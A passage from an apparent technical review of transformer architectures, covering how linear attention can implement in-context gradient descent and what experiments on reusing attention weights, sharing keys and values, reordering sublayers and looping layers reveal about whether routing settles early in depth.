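In the arithmetic studies, attention mainly delivers information that the last position then processes. But attention can also improve a numerical estimate directly, one layer at a time. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed this for linear regression, where the model has to predict the output for a new input from pairs of inputs and outputs in the prompt.

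They used linear attention, which leaves out softmax, so the weights can take any size and need not sum to 1. Suppose the current estimate of the relationship is y = Wx. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples changes the prediction for a new input q by

(η / N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ·q)

where η is the step size. This is the output of a linear attention head. The new input q is the query, each example's input xᵢ is a key, and the remaining error yᵢ − Wxᵢ is the value. The same layer also updates the errors stored with the examples, so the next layer can take another step.

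With one example, x = 1 and y = 2, a new input of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the correct prediction is 2. Starting from W = 0, three layers give:

| Layer | Remaining error before the layer | Correction | Prediction after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The query and key are the same in every layer, so the attention weight is too. Only the value changes, and the prediction becomes more exact. This is the frame–precision pattern across depth rather than training time. But it contradicts the testable form of claim (a), because every layer needs new information from the example's position. If layer 3 could not read the example, the prediction would stay at 1.5.

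Freezing the example would also make the prediction overshoot. If the example's stored error stayed at 1 after the first layer, each later layer would add 0.5 to the prediction, which would reach 2 at layer 3 and 2.5 at layer 4.

Training can produce this algorithm. von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs, and its predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. After they corrected for differences in scale, averaging the layer's weights with hand-built ones left the error unchanged.

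Models with two or five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs in each layer:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here I is the identity matrix, X contains the example inputs, and γ sets the strength of the change. The transformation shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which helps the error fall at a more even rate. Because the queries and keys come from these inputs, the attention weights now change from layer to layer. Unlike the one-example calculation, the trained models therefore refine the routing and the values together.

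In another experiment, the inputs and outputs were separate tokens, as they would be in ordinary text. A two-layer model then matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Its first layer appeared to copy each output to the position of its input, and its second layer performed the step. Attention did both the early routing and the later numerical refinement.

These models were small, and the match was weaker with softmax and normalisation, so the results don't establish that language models use the same method. But they suggest why tasks might differ in how many layers of attention they need. The last position can collect two or three numbers in a couple of layers and then add them. In regression by gradient descent, each correction depends on the errors that remain in all the examples, so each correction requires attending to the examples again.

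Later work describes faster algorithms. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies models that learn different effective step sizes for different directions. This matters when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. With a single step size, a step that halves the error in one direction may reduce it by only 0.5% in a direction where the average squared input is a hundred times smaller.

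*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which accounts for how the gradient changes, rather than gradient descent. With a second-order rate, each step roughly squares the relative error instead of reducing it by a fixed factor. In the one-example problem, starting from a relative error of one half, the predictions would be 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, compared with 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 for gradient descent. After four steps, the prediction would be within 0.01 of the answer, so later layers would make only tiny adjustments even if they kept attending to the examples.

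## Architectures that change what each layer can do

In the regression example, every layer uses the same attention weight and only the value changes. Researchers have built similar language models, in which one layer computes attention weights and later layers reuse them with their own values. If early layers determine which tokens matter and later layers only refine the result, these models should perform almost as well as standard ones, and designs that disrupt this division of labour should perform worse.

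A model trained with a changed design can adapt to it, so its success shows that a division of labour is possible, but not that ordinary models use it.

The designs differ in what they leave a later layer free to do.

| What the model gives up | What the later layer can still do | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | Nothing | The model can do without the layer |
| The layer's own attention weights | Apply its own value and output matrices | The layer needs no new routing |
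| The layer's own choice of candidate tokens | Weight the chosen tokens itself | The layer needs no new sources |
| The layer's own keys and values | Choose tokens with its own queries | The layer needs no separate reading of each token |

Reusing attention weights is a more direct test of stable routing than removing layers. If a model works without a late layer, it may not have needed that layer's output, so the result doesn't show where the layer attended. A layer that reuses another layer's attention weights still collects information from earlier tokens, so if the model needs that information and still works, the reused routing was good enough. The most informative experiments therefore compare reusing attention with removing it.

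### Reusing attention weights in BERT

*Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer* (2019) found that layers 2 to 6 of a translation model had almost the same self-attention weights. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) measured this similarity in BERT, on a scale where 1 means identical weights. In a 24-layer version, the best-matched heads in neighbouring layers scored about 0.8 and the worst-matched below 0.5. Models trained on random data had less similar heads, even when they processed Wikipedia text, so the similarity comes from learning language rather than from the design alone.

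The researchers then trained BERT-Large with 12 of its 24 layers reusing attention weights, which saved 8% of the parameters and 10% of the computation. The table shows results for several ways of choosing those layers and for a version that had no attention in 12 layers. Pre-training accuracy is the share of hidden words the model filled in correctly. MNLI tests how well a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another.

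| Version of BERT-Large | Pre-training accuracy | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.8 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Reuse in early layers | 73.6 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| Reuse in alternate layers | 73.9 | 87.3 | 82.3 |
| Reuse in late layers | 74.1 | 87.2 | 81.7 |
| No attention in 12 layers | 73.4 | 87.3 | 81.8 |

Reusing routing in late layers gave the best pre-training accuracy but the lowest scores on both tasks after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result does not fit claim (a), because if routing settled early in depth, late layers should be the best place to reuse it. In the early-reuse version, layers 2 to 13 used weights that layer 1 had computed from the token embeddings, while layers 14 to 24 computed their own. BERT could apparently work with crude routing in its lower half as long as the upper half could compute new routing.

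The differences are small, however. Standard BERT-Large varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between training runs on these two tasks, and removing attention from half the layers lowered scores by less than 0.7 points. Because removal does so little harm, successful reuse is weak evidence that the reused routing was right.

Reuse can still be worthwhile. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues used the saved parameters to add two layers, the SQuAD 2.0 score rose to 83.4. In T5-Base, which has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, reuse in half the layers sped up training by 18% and slightly raised average scores on two sets of language tasks.

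### Reusing attention weights in Llama

*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared attention in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most heads had a close match in the neighbouring layer, although the two layers' queries, keys and values were much less alike. The frame–precision account would predict this if routing persists while the content passed along changes.

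Attention sinks may explain part of the similarity. Mu and colleagues treat a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between two distributions) below 0.1 as high similarity. Suppose two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and divide the rest among different tokens, with no overlap. Their divergence is about 0.07, using natural logarithms, so they would count as highly similar even though they share no useful source.

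The researchers also tested reuse in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Copying weights directly from the layer below worked badly, partly because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 may receive the weights of a head with an unrelated function. Their method, LiSA, adds a small network that recombines the borrowed heads. LiSA also computes a correction from the current layer's input, using queries and keys with 20 entries per head instead of 128. Applying LiSA to 17 layers requires training 56 million parameters, or 0.7% of the total.

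| Change to Llama 3 8B | Average performance kept | GSM8K | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51.7% | 3.5 |
| Copied weights in 10 late layers | 90.3% | 26.2% | 39.2 |
| Copied weights in 17 layers | 50.8% | 1.7% | 936 |
| LiSA in 17 layers | 97.0% | 45.9% | 3.8 |
| LiSA in 27 layers | 89.3% | 31.8% | 4.4 |

LiSA processed about 10% more tokens per second with 17 layers and 20% more with 27. But its correction gives every layer its own small routing mechanism, so its success shows only that most layers can route with far fewer parameters, not that their routing stays the same.

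A mixed version comes closer to testing whether routing is stable. Ten deep layers used copied weights without correction, while seven other layers used a simpler form of LiSA. After training, this model kept 94.8% of the original performance and scored 42.8% on GSM8K, so the late layers could work with copied weights once the model had adapted to them.

An experiment by Mu and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They replaced individual layers' attention weights with either those of the layer below or uniform weights, which treat every available token alike. Even borrowed weights could make performance collapse in early layers, while uniform weights did little harm in deep ones. A layer that works with uniform attention will probably work with borrowed attention too, whether or not its own attention resembles that of the layer below.

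The depth at which accurate weights stopped mattering also depended on the task. To keep 90% of its performance, the model needed accurate weights only in the early layers for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but in the first half of the layers for MMLU and in most layers for GSM8K. Claim (a) therefore fits the easy PIQA task much better than the multi-step GSM8K task.

Mu and colleagues also trained 12-layer models with 164 million parameters from scratch. The model with copied attention weights in eight layers averaged 43.2% on six tests, compared with 43.4% for the standard model. These tests could hardly have detected a loss, since several scores were close to chance. Layers 5, 9 and 12 also computed new attention weights, so the model did not have to rely on its earliest routing throughout.

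### Reusing the choice of tokens

Sparse attention allows a less strict kind of reuse, in which layers share a selection of tokens but each computes its own attention weights over them. In the design that *IndexCache* (2026) modifies, a small module called an indexer scores all earlier tokens and selects the 2,048 that the layer can attend to. *IndexCache* removes the indexer from some layers, which use the selection made by an earlier layer instead.

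This corresponds to the weaker version of claim (a), that late layers need no new sources. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the idea in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 69 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Different layers selected only partly overlapping sets of tokens, but the tokens selected by a neighbouring layer received 93.2% of the target layer's attention when that layer attended to all tokens.

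The remaining 6.8% could matter more than its size suggests. If most of a layer's attention goes to a sink and to nearby tokens, which almost any selection would include, the missing part may contain the one distant token that holds the answer. The finding also concerns neighbouring layers. In the final design, the first layer of each group selects tokens for the whole group, so a 40-layer model with groups of four, for example, would still make ten selections. Training also optimises each indexer for all the layers in its group, so its selection may differ from one made for its own layer alone.

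### Sharing keys and values

Sharing keys and values restricts a layer in the opposite way. The layer can still use its own queries to attend to different tokens, but it can't extract anything new from those tokens. As with grouped-query attention, the main benefit is lower memory use.

In the retrained Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, the upper layers shared one set of keys and values with little loss. Su describes two designs that also reuse keys or values across layers. YOCO computes one set of keys and values for the whole text and reuses it across layers. SkipV1Former replaces half the value heads in each deeper layer with those of the first layer, which cuts the stored keys and values by about 25% and improves perplexity. In designs that share only keys and values, each layer keeps its own output matrix, so part of the value pathway can still differ between layers.

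Su's experiments compare what later layers gain from early routing and from early content. The models have about 450 million parameters and were each trained on 10 billion tokens. Every layer combines its own queries, keys and values with those of the first layer, in learned proportions. All the models in the table also have gates on their attention outputs.

| What later layers take partly from the first layer | Perplexity |
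|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.64 |
| Values | 14.25 |
| Values and gates | 14.22 to 14.24 |
| Values, gates, queries and keys | 14.21 to 14.22 |

Almost all the improvement came from the early values, and early queries and keys added almost nothing. Later layers evidently benefit from the first layer's content as well as their own, so their values aren't simply more exact versions of the early ones. The result doesn't show whether early queries and keys added so little because later layers need different routing or because they can reproduce the early routing without help.

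### Moving attention towards the bottom

A designer can also change the order of the sublayers. Press, Smith and Levy (2019), in *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, trained language models with randomly ordered sublayers. The better models tended to have more attention sublayers near the bottom and more feed-forward sublayers near the top.

The sandwich transformer starts with several attention sublayers, alternates attention and feed-forward sublayers in the middle, and ends with several feed-forward sublayers. The main model had about 247 million parameters and 16 sublayers of each kind, with six attention sublayers before the alternating section and six feed-forward sublayers after it. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from about 18.6 to 17.96 with no additional parameters.

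The top seven of the sandwich model's 32 sublayers cannot read other positions, yet its predictions improved. This is good evidence that a language model can finish routing before the end of the stack. The comparison is also fairer than the one using the small hidden-state model trained without late attention, because the sandwich model moves attention instead of removing it. But the same order did not improve translation, and average perplexity is a weak measure of performance on tasks that require late retrieval from a long text.

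### Looped models

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times, so one layer works at several depths. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that the stages of computation tend to repeat within each loop. If the stages depended only on total depth, the first pass would instead gather information and the last would refine the prediction.

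They measured how widely attention spreads in each layer, using attention entropy divided by its maximum possible value, on 256 GSM8K problems. They then correlated the pattern across one loop, including any layers before and after it, with the pattern across an ordinary model.

| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Loops in training | Correlation with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
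| Retrofitted Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 0.89 |
| Parcae, 770 million | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125, 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | −0.24 |

The high correlation for Retrofitted Llama is unsurprising, because its developers built it from an ordinary Llama model. Parcae is better evidence, since it learned the pattern from scratch. However, its training varied the number of loops and occasionally used only one, which made the model an ordinary transformer for that step. To rule out this influence, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with exactly four loops and a loss only on the final output. These also developed repeating stages, though the match with an ordinary model was weaker in some designs.

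In Ouro, the fourth loop starts after 72 of the model's 96 layer applications, and its first layers return to early-stage work. Logit-lens accuracy falls at the start of each loop after the first and then recovers, as if the model were moving its state out of the output format and back. A layer's role in such a model depends more on its place in the block than on how much computation came before it. This is evidence against a general rule that routing must finish early, although the shared weights force some of the repetition.

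Huginn-0125 shows that the stages are not inevitable. It normalises the residual stream after every sublayer, which prevents massive activations from forming. When researchers removed the feed-forward output that creates these activations in Retrofitted Llama, its stages also no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. This supports a link between massive activations and the stages, though the removal may have damaged the model in other ways.

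### Stable attention across loops

Attention maps in looped models can become stable for a simple reason. In three of the four models, each layer's state X approaches a fixed value that returns in every loop. Blayney and colleagues proved that the change in a layer's attention map from loop t − 1 to loop t is at most

C × ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖

where C depends on the query and key matrices and on the size of the states. Once the state stops changing, so must the attention map.

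The value matrices are also the same in every loop, so a constant state produces constant values as well as constant attention. Routing and content therefore settle together, with no further refinement in later loops, so this stability is not the frame–precision dissociation.

The researchers found no meaningful fall in the entropy of the predictions from one loop to the next, so the later loops did not mainly sharpen confidence either. In Huginn-0125, a linear probe's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose for about ten loops and then levelled off, so the early loops improved the information in the model's state.

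Ouro does not reach a fixed state. Its attention maps are similar across the first eight loops, but its stages drift when it runs for many more loops than in training. A controlled experiment with 140-million-parameter models also suggests that stability and consistent stages are linked. Each loop multiplied the previous state by a fixed factor before adding the new computation. With a factor of 0.25, the stages stayed the same up to 128 loops, although training used at most 16. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and perplexity rose.

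### A different sequence of layers for each input

If each layer had a fixed and necessary role, a trained model should need its layers in the standard order. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* without changing any weights. For each problem, they searched for a "program", a sequence of layers made by skipping or repeating blocks of up to four layers, and counted it as valid if it led to the correct answer.

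They tested four models on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Changes allowed | Easiest problems solved | Hardest problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 8.6% |
| Skipping | 67.1% | 18.7% |
| Repeating | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Both | 92.4% | 44.2% |

Across the models, 71.9% of the problems that the standard layer order solved could also be solved by a shorter program. For 34.0% of the problems that the standard order got wrong, a shorter program gave the right answer. The same model can therefore reach a correct answer through different sequences of layers, which is evidence against layers having strictly fixed roles.

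The large gains are less impressive than they look, because the search checks each attempt against the correct answer. If each altered program had an independent 5% chance of producing that answer, trying 50 would succeed 92% of the time, even if none suited the problem better than the others.

Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a program from the problem alone, which removes this advantage. On separate test problems, the network raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.4% to 61.0% at the easiest level and from 11.7% to 16.0% at the hardest. In a 24-layer Qwen model, the chosen programs averaged 23.3 layers on the easiest problems and 23.8 on the hardest, about as long as the standard program.

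Shorter programs for problems the model already solves are also compatible with claim (c), because skipping late layers that only changed confidence would not change the answer. To distinguish this explanation from a lack of fixed roles, researchers would need to know how deep the skipped layers are.

The valid programs also kept much of the original order. More than half of their segments were single layers, most segments repeated at most once, and long jumps were rare. This is partly because the search could only skip or repeat short blocks. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the need for every individual layer than against a broad progression from early to late work.
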